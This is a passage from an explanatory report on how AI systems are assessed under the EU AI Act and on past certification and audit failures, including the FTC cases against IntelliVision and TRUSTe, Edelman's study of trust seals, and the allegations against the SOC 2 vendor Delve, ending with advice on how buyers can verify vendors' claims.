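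The declaration is still worth something to the retailer. Unlike New York City's law, the AI Act puts the main duty on the company that built the tool, which must test it and document the results. The retailer must receive instructions that state the tool's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions also go into the database, so a rejected applicant could look them up. A provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (The limit is the lower of the two for small and mid-sized firms.)

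The retailer does not get an independent check of the provider's testing. If the provider tested the tool on tidy CVs from recent graduates and decided that they were representative, nobody else has to review that decision before the tool goes on sale.

### The stadium's system: the standards decide

The stadium's system is also in Annex III, but under point 1, biometrics. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, its provider can use internal control if it has applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place, to demonstrate compliance with the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII.

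| Situation of the biometric provider | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full | Provider's choice of internal control or a notified body |
| Applies only part of a harmonised standard, or none of it | Notified body |
| No harmonised standards or common specifications exist | Notified body |
| The EU has published a standard with a restriction | Notified body, but only for the restricted part |

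A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still show that it does not. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself give this presumption.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing the standards for the AI Act. The first to reach public consultation was the draft standard prEN 18286, on quality management. According to the law firm CMS's commentary, *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft came out on 30 October 2025 and turns Article 17 into controls that an organisation can implement and audit. Its definition of quality differs from that of most management standards. In *prEN 18286*, the text on the website of the Greek standards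 body ELOT, quality means compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. This partly answers the complaint that organisations with management-system certificates set their own objectives.

But prEN 18286 could not by itself free the stadium's provider from using a notified body. It covers Article 17, which is in a different part of the Act, on the provider's duties. Under Article 43, the provider would also need standards for demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements for it, on matters like data, human oversight and accuracy.

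According to VDE, a German technical association, the draft standard prEN 18285 will set out the phases of the assessment, the kinds of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements, and the roles of the provider and the assessor. Two notified bodies that followed it should ask for similar evidence. Without it, one might accept a summary of the stadium system's error rates while another insisted on results by age, sex and skin colour.

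Until the delayed standards are ready, every provider of a remote biometric identification system has to go to a notified body. Once the standards cover all the requirements, a provider that follows them can assess itself, and then none of the eight areas in Annex III will require an outsider. Independent scrutiny could therefore fall as the rules become more complete. Good standards would make up for some of the loss by giving authorities something precise to check, but not all of it, because a provider can misread a standard or apply it carelessly.

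### What a notified body examines

Suppose the stadium's provider has to use a notified body. It makes two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the technical documentation of the face recognition system. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes an examination that becomes more intrusive if the body has doubts:

1. The body reads the documents. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
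2. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests.
3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must run adequate tests itself.
4. It can inspect the trained model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it gives reasons for its request.

A notified body that finds the provider's tests satisfactory can therefore issue a certificate without running its own tests on the system. The certificate's official name, "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", reflects this. Because an outsider has judged the evidence, the system has had much more independent scrutiny than the CV tool gets, but less than IDx-DR had, where independent experts graded the photographs and an outside firm held the results.

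If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. The provider can't try a more lenient notified body at the same time, because each application must include a written declaration that no other notified body has received it. *Article 45* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires notified bodies to inform one another of any certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw. Illinois has no such protection. But the provider still chooses the notified body, so the body has the usual incentive to keep its customer happy.

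A certificate for the stadium's system can last at most four years, and one for AI in a product covered by other safety laws at most five, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. The provider can renew either certificate after a new assessment. While a certificate is valid, the notified body carries out "periodic audits" of the quality management system, during which it may test the AI system again. Annex VII sets no frequency for these audits, so a buyer should ask when the notified body last visited and whether it tested anything.

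If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. In 2026 the European Union added another special case, for high-risk systems built on a general-purpose AI model that the same provider, or another company in its group, developed. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible for it and entrusts the work to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays the body directly, but the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly. This should weaken the auditee-pays problem, since the body must satisfy the Commission as well as the provider.

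### DEKRA's accreditation is not a notification

DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, announced in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for AI biometric systems. A March 2026 trade news report by Biometric Update, *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, calls DEKRA the first organisation "officially authorized" to carry out conformity assessments of these systems under the Act. DEKRA's *EU AI Act* page describes the company as "authorized to perform conformity assessments" on all three categories of biometric system.

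Those descriptions treat two steps as one. By accrediting DEKRA, the Dutch council attested that DEKRA is competent to do the work. DEKRA also needs a member state's authority to designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states. They then have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence of competence. The body may start work as a notified body only after that period, and only if nobody objects. The 2026 Regulation states that only bodies designated under the AI Act can carry out the Act's conformity assessments, apart from a transitional rule for AI in products.

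BSI (2026) announced on 24 March that it had received a temporary accreditation from the same Dutch council, also for biometric systems. Neither accreditation proves that the company holding it has been notified. The provider of the stadium's system should look for the company in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, before paying for an assessment.

It should also check the scope of the body's designation. The 2026 Regulation introduced a list of codes for notified bodies, with separate codes for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation (grouping people by physical traits) and emotion recognition. Other codes describe the technology. To assess the stadium's system, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for image and video processing. A body designated only for emotion recognition could not assess it. There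 are also codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies, including agents.

A buyer may come across other certificates from the same companies. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI launched assurance schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management. A certificate from a voluntary scheme may be useful evidence, but it cannot replace the one that Annex VII requires.

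If a member state's authority finds that a notified body no longer meets the requirements or is failing in its duties, the authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act.

### AI inside products that other laws cover

A version of the eye-disease detector sold in Europe would take a different route because it is a medical device. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment into class IIa or higher, and makers of devices in those classes normally need a notified body. From August 2028, that body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of its medical device assessment.

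AI in a product is high-risk under this route only if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. The 2026 Regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that shortens waiting times for a lift would not normally count, but software whose failure could close the doors on a passenger would.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards, and a toymaker, for example, may be able to do this. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the toymaker keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Such a toy may therefore carry a CE marking without an outsider having assessed it.

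Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped the procedures in all these laws and found that many fit AI badly. Their employer, DAkkS, accredits assessment bodies in Germany, so it has an interest in how much outside assessment the law requires, but their argument does not depend on that. Many of the procedures were designed for physical production, and under some of them an assessor examines a sample of the product but never looks at how the company is run. That may be enough for a pressure valve, which will work much the same next year, but not for an AI system that keeps learning or behaves unpredictably, because its safety depends on how the company notices and handles problems after the sale.

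The Commission proposed to fix this by requiring an assessment of the quality management system, but its proposal also deleted the rule that the assessor must examine the AI system's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that an assessor could then have checked the company without assessing the AI. The final Regulation, which legislators adopted after the article was accepted, requires the assessor to examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation, and Annex VII adds periodic audits. At least as written, the Regulation addresses their main complaint.

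A product counts as high-risk only if the law covering that type of product requires a third-party assessment, so an exemption in that law also exempts the product from the AI Act's requirements. Most custom-made medical devices have such an exemption. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment which could cause death. It is in the highest risk class for medical devices, yet its maker would not have to meet any of Articles 9 to 15. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this gap, and the 2026 amendments do not close it.

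The product route is still changing. The 2026 Regulation removed machinery from it, and the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Vehicles were already excluded. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where a product law protects people well enough for some of the AI Act's requirements to be limited. The European Commission's (2025) proposal on medical devices would amend the AI Act's list of product laws again, so the eye-disease detector's route could change before anyone uses it.

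There may also be a shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws can check AI requirements for now, if their existing notification included an assessment of their independence and competence on certain points. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the Regulation's preamble, their temporary power lasts 18 months and ends on that date, six months before the duties for AI in products begin. A body that applies just before the deadline could still be waiting for a decision when manufacturers need its services. To speed up designation, a body that works under several product laws will have to apply only once, and some bodies will be able to combine that application with one under a product law.

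### Changes, monitoring and withdrawal

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in advance in its technical documentation do not count. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that under internal control nobody outside the company reviews the plan.

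Suppose both providers replace the model their systems use. The CV tool's provider itself decides whether the change is substantial. If it concludes that the new model does not affect compliance, it keeps selling under the same declaration. The stadium's provider must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This is a big practical advantage of using a notified body, because a company with a release date is a poor judge of whether its own update needs months of extra work.

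A customer can become a provider without meaning to. If the retailer told its refund agent to rank job applicants, it would turn a system that is not high-risk into a high-risk one. The retailer would then take on the provider's duties, including the assessment. The software company would have to give the retailer documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system.

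Every provider of a high-risk system must also collect and analyse data throughout the system's life on how it performs in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, only three months before the first deadline. To monitor the CV tool usefully, the provider would need to ask employers for selection rates by group, which some may not record or want to share.

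If the stadium's system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal the decision. The CV tool has no certificate to withdraw, but its provider must by law correct it or take it off the market, and a national market surveillance authority can order this. Both depend on someone noticing that the tool is failing.

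### Whether self-assessment is enough

The European Commission's *Recital 125* page explains why legislators chose internal control for CV tools, and the reason was not that they thought the tools harmless. It says that developing third-party assessment for high-risk AI is important, but that professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and the risks here are different, so outside assessment should be limited "at least in an initial phase". An engineer who has spent 20 years testing lifts may not know how to tell whether a hiring tool is unfair to older women. A certificate from that engineer would cost the provider money and might persuade the retailer to stop asking questions about the tool.

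If every provider of software for schools, employers, banks and courts needed a notified body by December 2027, a handful of newly accredited companies could not assess them all. Good products would be delayed, and the notified bodies would be under pressure to rush their assessments.

These are good arguments for starting with internal control, but weaker ones for keeping it. The provider wants to sell the product, and it judges the product against a threshold it chose itself. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the provider checks its quality management system only once, whereas a notified body would audit it repeatedly. Complaints will not reveal much of the harm, because an applicant wrongly rejected by a CV tool usually never learns why.

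Much will depend on the national authorities. New York's experience is discouraging because the city's reviewers missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors found in the same audits. Even without inspections, companies have some reason to be careful, because a CE marking does not protect them from product liability, as Jacobs and colleagues note.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough capable notified bodies. It has no data yet on how well internal control works, because the duties have not started. Authorities could collect some by retesting a random sample of self-assessed systems. If 12 of 60 CV tools failed, the failure rate among all such tools would plausibly lie between about 12% and 32%. Running the same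 test on systems certified by notified bodies would show whether those bodies catch faults that providers miss.

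## Claims that went beyond the evidence: IntelliVision, TRUSTe and Delve

From December 2027, a company that sells a CV-ranking tool in the EU will have to test it before declaring that it complies with the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, of advertising it as accurate and unbiased without adequate tests. The FTC also accused TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, of skipping checks it had promised. More recently, anonymous customers accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for security audits, of writing the auditors' conclusions before the audits took place.

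### How NIST tests face recognition

IntelliVision claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. A buyer could compare this claim with results published by NIST, which has tested face recognition software for many years. A developer sends NIST a working copy of its algorithm, and NIST runs it on images that developers never see.

In the simplest test, the software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats them as photographs of the same person. NIST measures two error rates:

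- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

A developer can lower either rate by moving the threshold, but the other rate rises. Software that rejected everybody would never make a false match. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST sets each one's threshold to give the same false match rate, for example one in a million, then compares their false non-match rates. It also runs tests in which the software searches a database of faces, as it would with the football stadium's cameras.

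As with AITE's leaderboard, a high rank in these tests is not a certificate, and it depends partly on how good the competing algorithms are. Suppose the best algorithm wrongly rejects 0.1% of genuine pairs and the 101st rejects 0.4%. On a household face recognition lock used ten times a day, the best would fail about 4 times a year and the other about 15. Many households would accept either. But both might do much worse with a cheap camera at night, and the version NIST tested may not be the version on sale.

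### The FTC's case against IntelliVision

In December 2024, the FTC announced its complaint against IntelliVision, whose software is used in home security systems and smart home touch panels. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* quotes the part of the complaint about NIST's rankings, and Mondaq's *Face value AI and facial recognition technology claims draw FTC scrutiny* describes the differences in error rates between groups.

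| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Outside the 100 best algorithms tested by NIST as of 19 December 2023 |
| No gender or racial bias | No adequate evidence; error rates differed between demographic groups |
| Training on millions of faces | About 100,000 people, plus altered versions of their photographs |
| A photo or video cannot trick the system | No adequate evidence |

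The ranking is strong evidence against the first claim. A developer can have several algorithms on NIST's list, so the 100 better algorithms may have come from fewer than 100 companies, but "one of the highest" is still hard to defend. The ranking does not show that the software was too inaccurate for a home security system.

The claim of zero bias would have been hard to support even with good results. Suppose a tester compares 10,000 pairs of different women and 10,000 pairs of different men, and the software makes ten false matches in each group. Both measured rates are 0.1%, but an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the true rates runs from 0.4 to 2.4, so the software could plausibly make false matches more than twice as often for women as for men. More comparisons would narrow the interval but could never reduce it to exactly 1. IntelliVision could have published such an interval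 and said that it had found no difference larger than a stated size.

The claim that the software "cannot be tricked" has the same problem. If 300 attempts to fool it with photographs all fail, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 1%, by the same calculation as for UiPath's scenarios. Those attempts also wouldn't test whether videos can fool it.

IntelliVision settled, so no judge ruled on the allegations. The FTC's order, which became final in January 2025, bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect fake faces. The order also bars any claim about effectiveness, accuracy, lack of bias or spoofing unless the company "possesses and relies on competent and reliable testing". This applies even to true claims. If IntelliVision guessed that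 its software was 99% accurate and was right, advertising the figure would still break the order.

As the FTC describes it, the order does not require independent testing or set a minimum accuracy. IntelliVision could sell mediocre software as long as its advertising matched the results of reliable tests. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744. The order binds only IntelliVision, but other companies' lawyers can read it as a guide to what the FTC expects.

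States have also begun to sue over claims about AI safety. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia each announced a lawsuit over the chatbot Grok. The defendants are SpaceX, its subsidiary X Corp., which runs the social network X, and the former xAI companies, which developed Grok. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the states accuse the companies of promising users safe products and effective safeguards while Grok was making sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also objects to how the companies designed the product.

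These cases may be harder to prove than IntelliVision's, at least on the claims alone. A claim to "one of the highest accuracy rates" can be checked against NIST's list, but there is no such list for "safe". One nonprofit estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, but did not assess whether the people in them had consented. If the states can show that the safeguards failed on anything like that scale, the companies will struggle to defend the word "effective".

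### TRUSTe's missed checks

TRUSTe sold privacy seals, which websites displayed to tell visitors that they met TRUSTe's requirements for handling personal data. It said on its website that it recertified every company with a seal each year, which in ISO/IEC's terms is surveillance.

In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised recertifications on more than 1,000 occasions between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe answered that these were less than 10% of its recertifications in that period, according to *Seal program TRUSTe settles FTC charges*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn. But visitors could not tell which seals TRUSTe had checked, so the missed checks made every seal a little less reliable.

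The FTC also complained that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, which is less than $200 for each missed check. In March 2015 the FTC (2015) approved a final order that forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes. TRUSTe could have complied with that rule while checking companies every three years, as long as it said so.

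### Whether websites with a seal were safer

Even a certifier that does all its checks can issue certificates that mislead people. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether websites with TRUSTe's seal were more trustworthy than others. He used traffic data from a large American internet provider to select about half a million of the most visited websites, then compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically.

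SiteAdvisor gave a new email address to each sign-up form it found, then counted the messages that arrived. It used separate virtual computers to install the programs that websites offered, then scanned for spyware. It also looked for problems such as scams, excessive pop-up adverts and links to other bad sites. Edelman made the same comparison for the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a rival programme run by the Better Business Bureau.

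| Websites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to fail SiteAdvisor's tests as websites without it, though almost 95% of them passed. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for traffic and type of site. It was smaller when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways, but it did not disappear.

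Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when the people keenest to join a scheme are the ones its operator least wants. A well-known shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious website may gain a lot. A careful certifier turns dubious websites away, but TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It reportedly revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The companies it certified also paid its fees, which were up to $7,999 a year. This is the same problem as in Illinois, where the auditee pays for the audit.

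Edelman shows with Bayes' rule that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy applicants are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Suppose there are 100 refund agents on the market, of which 80 are reliable, and two schemes certify some of them:

| | Careful scheme | Lax scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents certified | 40 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Unreliable agents certified | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
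| Share of certified agents that are reliable | 95% | 67% |

A retailer that picked an agent at random would have an 80% chance of getting a reliable one, but a 67% chance if it picked only among agents with the lax certificate. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy websites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

He also found that the share of untrustworthy websites among TRUSTe's members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This fits his theory that a certifier can start with respectable members and then sell the resulting reputation to worse ones. The trend is rough because he had to judge each website's past behaviour by its recent behaviour.

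TRUSTe had already objected to an earlier version of the study. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards rating websites as untrustworthy. It added that two of the four companies Edelman had singled out were no longer members and that a database error had put another on its list. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

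The objection about SiteAdvisor is partly right. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict the software a website offered or how many emails it sent, so a website could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study shows that visitors were mistaken if they took the seal as a general sign of safety, which is how Edelman argues people read it. It does not show that TRUSTe's members broke its rules, or even that they handled personal data worse than other websites did.

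His conclusion that BBBOnLine's seal had some positive value is much weaker, because it depends on only three untrustworthy websites. By Wilson's formula, the 95% interval for BBBOnLine's failure rate runs from about 0.4% to 3.0%, which includes the 2.5% rate for websites without the seal. Among websites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect of BBBOnLine's seal was negative, though not statistically significant.

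BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe did. It required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The process was slow, and the programme reported only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants. Careful checks may produce a better certificate, but too few companies may want it.

### What a SOC 2 report is

Business customers often ask software companies for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, for which a licensed accountant examines the controls that protect customers' data. A Type I report gives the accountant's opinion on whether those controls were suitably designed on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a stated period.

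The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these examinations. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an April 2026 interview in the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 "is not a certification", although in ISO/IEC's vocabulary any third party's attestation is one. Pawlicki's reason is that examinations differ too much for a single badge. They can cover any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two companies with the same badge may have had quite different controls examined.

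For the customer-service agent, a SOC 2 report on security might describe how the vendor limits who can edit the agent's instructions and how quickly it removes former employees' access. The accountant would test a sample of cases and report any exceptions. The report would help the retailer judge how safe its customers' data is, but not how often the agent pays the right refund.

Dozens of companies now sell SOC 2 software that can pull evidence straight from a client's systems, which saves the client and the accountant a lot of work. But some vendors promise a result within weeks or even hours. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, accountants complained of reports that looked like templates. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, the firm that audited UiPath, said "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all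 exactly the same" apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with the firms that sign cheap reports, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing them.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, one of these software vendors, started in 2023 and raised $32 million in July 2025 on a promise to use AI to get companies through audits in days. In March 2026, an anonymous author called DeepDelver accused it of faking the results. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) describes working for one of the company's clients and investigating with people from other clients after someone emailed hundreds of them about a publicly accessible spreadsheet that contained their audit reports.

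The figures below come from IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a security research firm's account, and the allegation about early drafts is also in Corporate Compliance Insights. DeepDelver alleges that:

- 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors
- all 259 Type II reports gave the auditor's conclusions in exactly the same words, including a sentence with a word missing
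- drafts contained test procedures and conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence
- Delve gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened
- almost all clients used one of two audit firms, which signed the reports without real checks

None of this is proven. DeepDelver is anonymous and admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, which gave them a reason to blame Delve. But the admission is embarrassing, which makes the account somewhat more believable.

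Identical wording could have an innocent explanation, because accountants normally use standard language for their opinions and an honest firm could copy the same typing error into hundreds of reports. Identical risks, samples and test results would be much harder to explain, because a hospital's supplier and a maker of voice agents should not have the same ones. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the conclusions before clients supplied evidence. If that is true, the reports could not have come from independent examinations, however well each client protected its data.

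Delve denied the allegations. It said it does not issue reports, independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, the evidence alleged to be fake consisted of standard templates, and clients can choose their own auditors. Even if independent auditors sign the reports, that does not establish who wrote them.

In April, Delve said it had removed audit firms "that don't meet our standards" from its network, and it offered clients free new audits. Co-founder Karun Kaushik apologised and wrote that the company "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. He conceded poor quality but not fabrication. Delve also parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, according to an Economic Times article reposted by Infinity Compliance.

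### The response of accountants and the courts

The AICPA has responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. Accounting firms that do SOC 2 work undergo peer review, in which other accountants check samples of their work. In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that when a reviewer sees signs of trouble, such as unreasonably short timelines, the review team may compare several files, often about five. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not adapt them to each client, the reviewer should treat the work as "nonconforming", meaning it falls materially short of professional standards.

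This is a sensible change, since somebody who reads only one report can't see that it follows a template. From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the people leading reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work. The possible consequences for a firm are fairly mild, such as changes to its quality management or an outsider's review of completed work. Peer review also can't catch a firm that never enrolled in it. Pawlicki says that an unenrolled or unlicensed person who signs a fraudulent report breaks state law, which makes it a matter for state authorities.

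In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, an accountant, doubts that anyone oversees SOC 2 audits closely. Responsibility is split between the AICPA, the state boards that govern accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which steps in when public companies are affected. Who checks is less clear when a private software company uses a report to win customers. Oversight has failed even under the stricter system for public companies, where the SEC charged the audit firm BF Borgers with fabricating documentation behind more than 1,500 filings.

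One of several lawsuits against Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, names Delve and another of its clients, Berrie AI, as defendants, according to an April Business Insider report that CorrMag reposted. The complaint repeats the claim that a whistleblower exposed misconduct at Delve. A complaint is one side's account, so it doesn't add to the evidence unless it includes new documents or testimony.

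### LiteLLM's breach

Berrie AI makes LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway. A gateway lets a company's software send requests to many language models through a single connection. The refund agent's vendor might use one to switch between models without rewriting its product.

In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, software that other companies install, in a supply-chain attack. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the attack affected thousands of firms and exposed Mercor's customer data and information about AI training. Meta paused its work with Mercor. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility, though it was unclear how the group had obtained Mercor's data, according to an article reposted by Infinity Compliance. By April Mercor faced at least four class actions,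 according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*.

The breach at LiteLLM, whose compliance Delve had handled, does not prove that the earlier reports were false. A SOC 2 report is an opinion on particular controls in a particular period. The attackers may have used a weakness outside the report's scope, or one that appeared after the period ended. Even good controls only reduce the chance of a breach.

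An invented example shows how much a breach might tell a customer. Suppose 1,000 companies have SOC 2 reports, of which 100 are fabricated. In a year, attackers breach 6% of the companies with fabricated reports and 2% of the others:

| | Fabricated report | Genuine report |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 100 | 900 |
| Breached | 6 | 18 |
| Not breached | 94 | 882 |

Six of the 24 breached companies have fabricated reports, so a breach would raise the chance that a company's report is fabricated from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to ask questions, but the report would still probably be genuine. A clean security record is also poor evidence that a report is sound, since 94 of the 100 companies in the table with fabricated reports had no breach that year.

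LiteLLM acted before the allegations against Delve were proven. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, its chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would repeat its SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 information security assessments, this time with Delve's competitor Vanta, and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM later announced the new SOC 2 report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Customers still need to read the report itself to find out who signed it, what it covers and whether the auditor found exceptions. The later announcement describes the work with Vanta on ISO/IEC 27001 but does not report a new certificate.

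### How to check a claim

A buyer can check most claims of this kind without technical skill. It should first ask the vendor for the full document, because a badge on a website omits almost everything that matters. SOC 2 reports are not public, so the buyer may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The buyer should then confirm the document with somebody other than the vendor.

| Claim | Where to confirm it | What to compare |
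|---|---|---|
| "Among the best in NIST's tests" | NIST's published results | Name and version of the algorithm, type of test, error rates |
| "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" | The certification body, then the accreditation body's website | Certificate number, legal name, scope, expiry date |
| "SOC 2 compliant" | The accounting firm, its state licence and its peer review record | Signature, type of report, period, subjects covered |
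| "CE marked" after an outside assessment | The notified body and the NANDO database | Four-digit number and scope of designation |
| A private seal or certificate | The register of whoever issued it | Requirements, last check, whether any outsider checks the issuer |

Buyers can also look up management system certificates in CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates set up by the International Accreditation Forum. A missing entry does not prove that a certificate is fake, but the buyer should then ask the certification body directly. The contact details should come from the accreditation body's website, because a forged certificate can include a false telephone number. The buyer should also check that the accreditation covers the standard named on the certificate.

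For SOC 2, Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) explains that anyone can look up an accounting firm's peer review status and the date of its latest review in an AICPA database. A good review is no guarantee, because reviewers see only some of a firm's work. The buyer can also ask how many reports the firm signs each year and how many people it has available to work on them. IANS also recommends asking whether the firm has a business relationship with the compliance software's supplier.

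The buyer should then read the scope. Plante Moran advises checking whether a report covers the vendor's own suppliers. Under the "inclusive" method, the accountant also examines the relevant controls at those suppliers, while the "carve-out" method leaves them out. If the refund agent's vendor sends every conversation to a language model on another company's servers, a carve-out report may not cover how that company handles them, and the retailer would need that company's report as well. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves. If the retailer never removes former employees' accounts, a former employee could steal data even though the vendor's controls work as described.

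The buyer should also check the report's dates. A Type II report for January to June 2026 does not cover an agent that the vendor launched in August. A signature dated before the period ended would be a serious warning, because the accountant could not yet have known whether the controls had worked throughout.

A template is harder to spot, but a retailer with many suppliers probably has several SOC 2 reports on file and can compare two from the same accounting firm, as the AICPA's reviewers now do. Standard wording in the opinion is normal, but identical risks and tests for a payroll company and a maker of AI agents suggest a template.

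Finally, the buyer can test a few of the claims itself. IANS suggests that companies pick five to ten controls at random from their own security pages and look for current evidence that each one exists. A customer could ask its vendor to do the same during a video call. DeepDelver alleges that more than half of the security measures on its company's page did not exist. If half of a long list were false, five random checks would find at least one false entry about 97% of the time. If only one in ten were false, five checks would find one about 41% of the time and ten checks about 65%, so a buyer with a lot at stake should ask for more checks.
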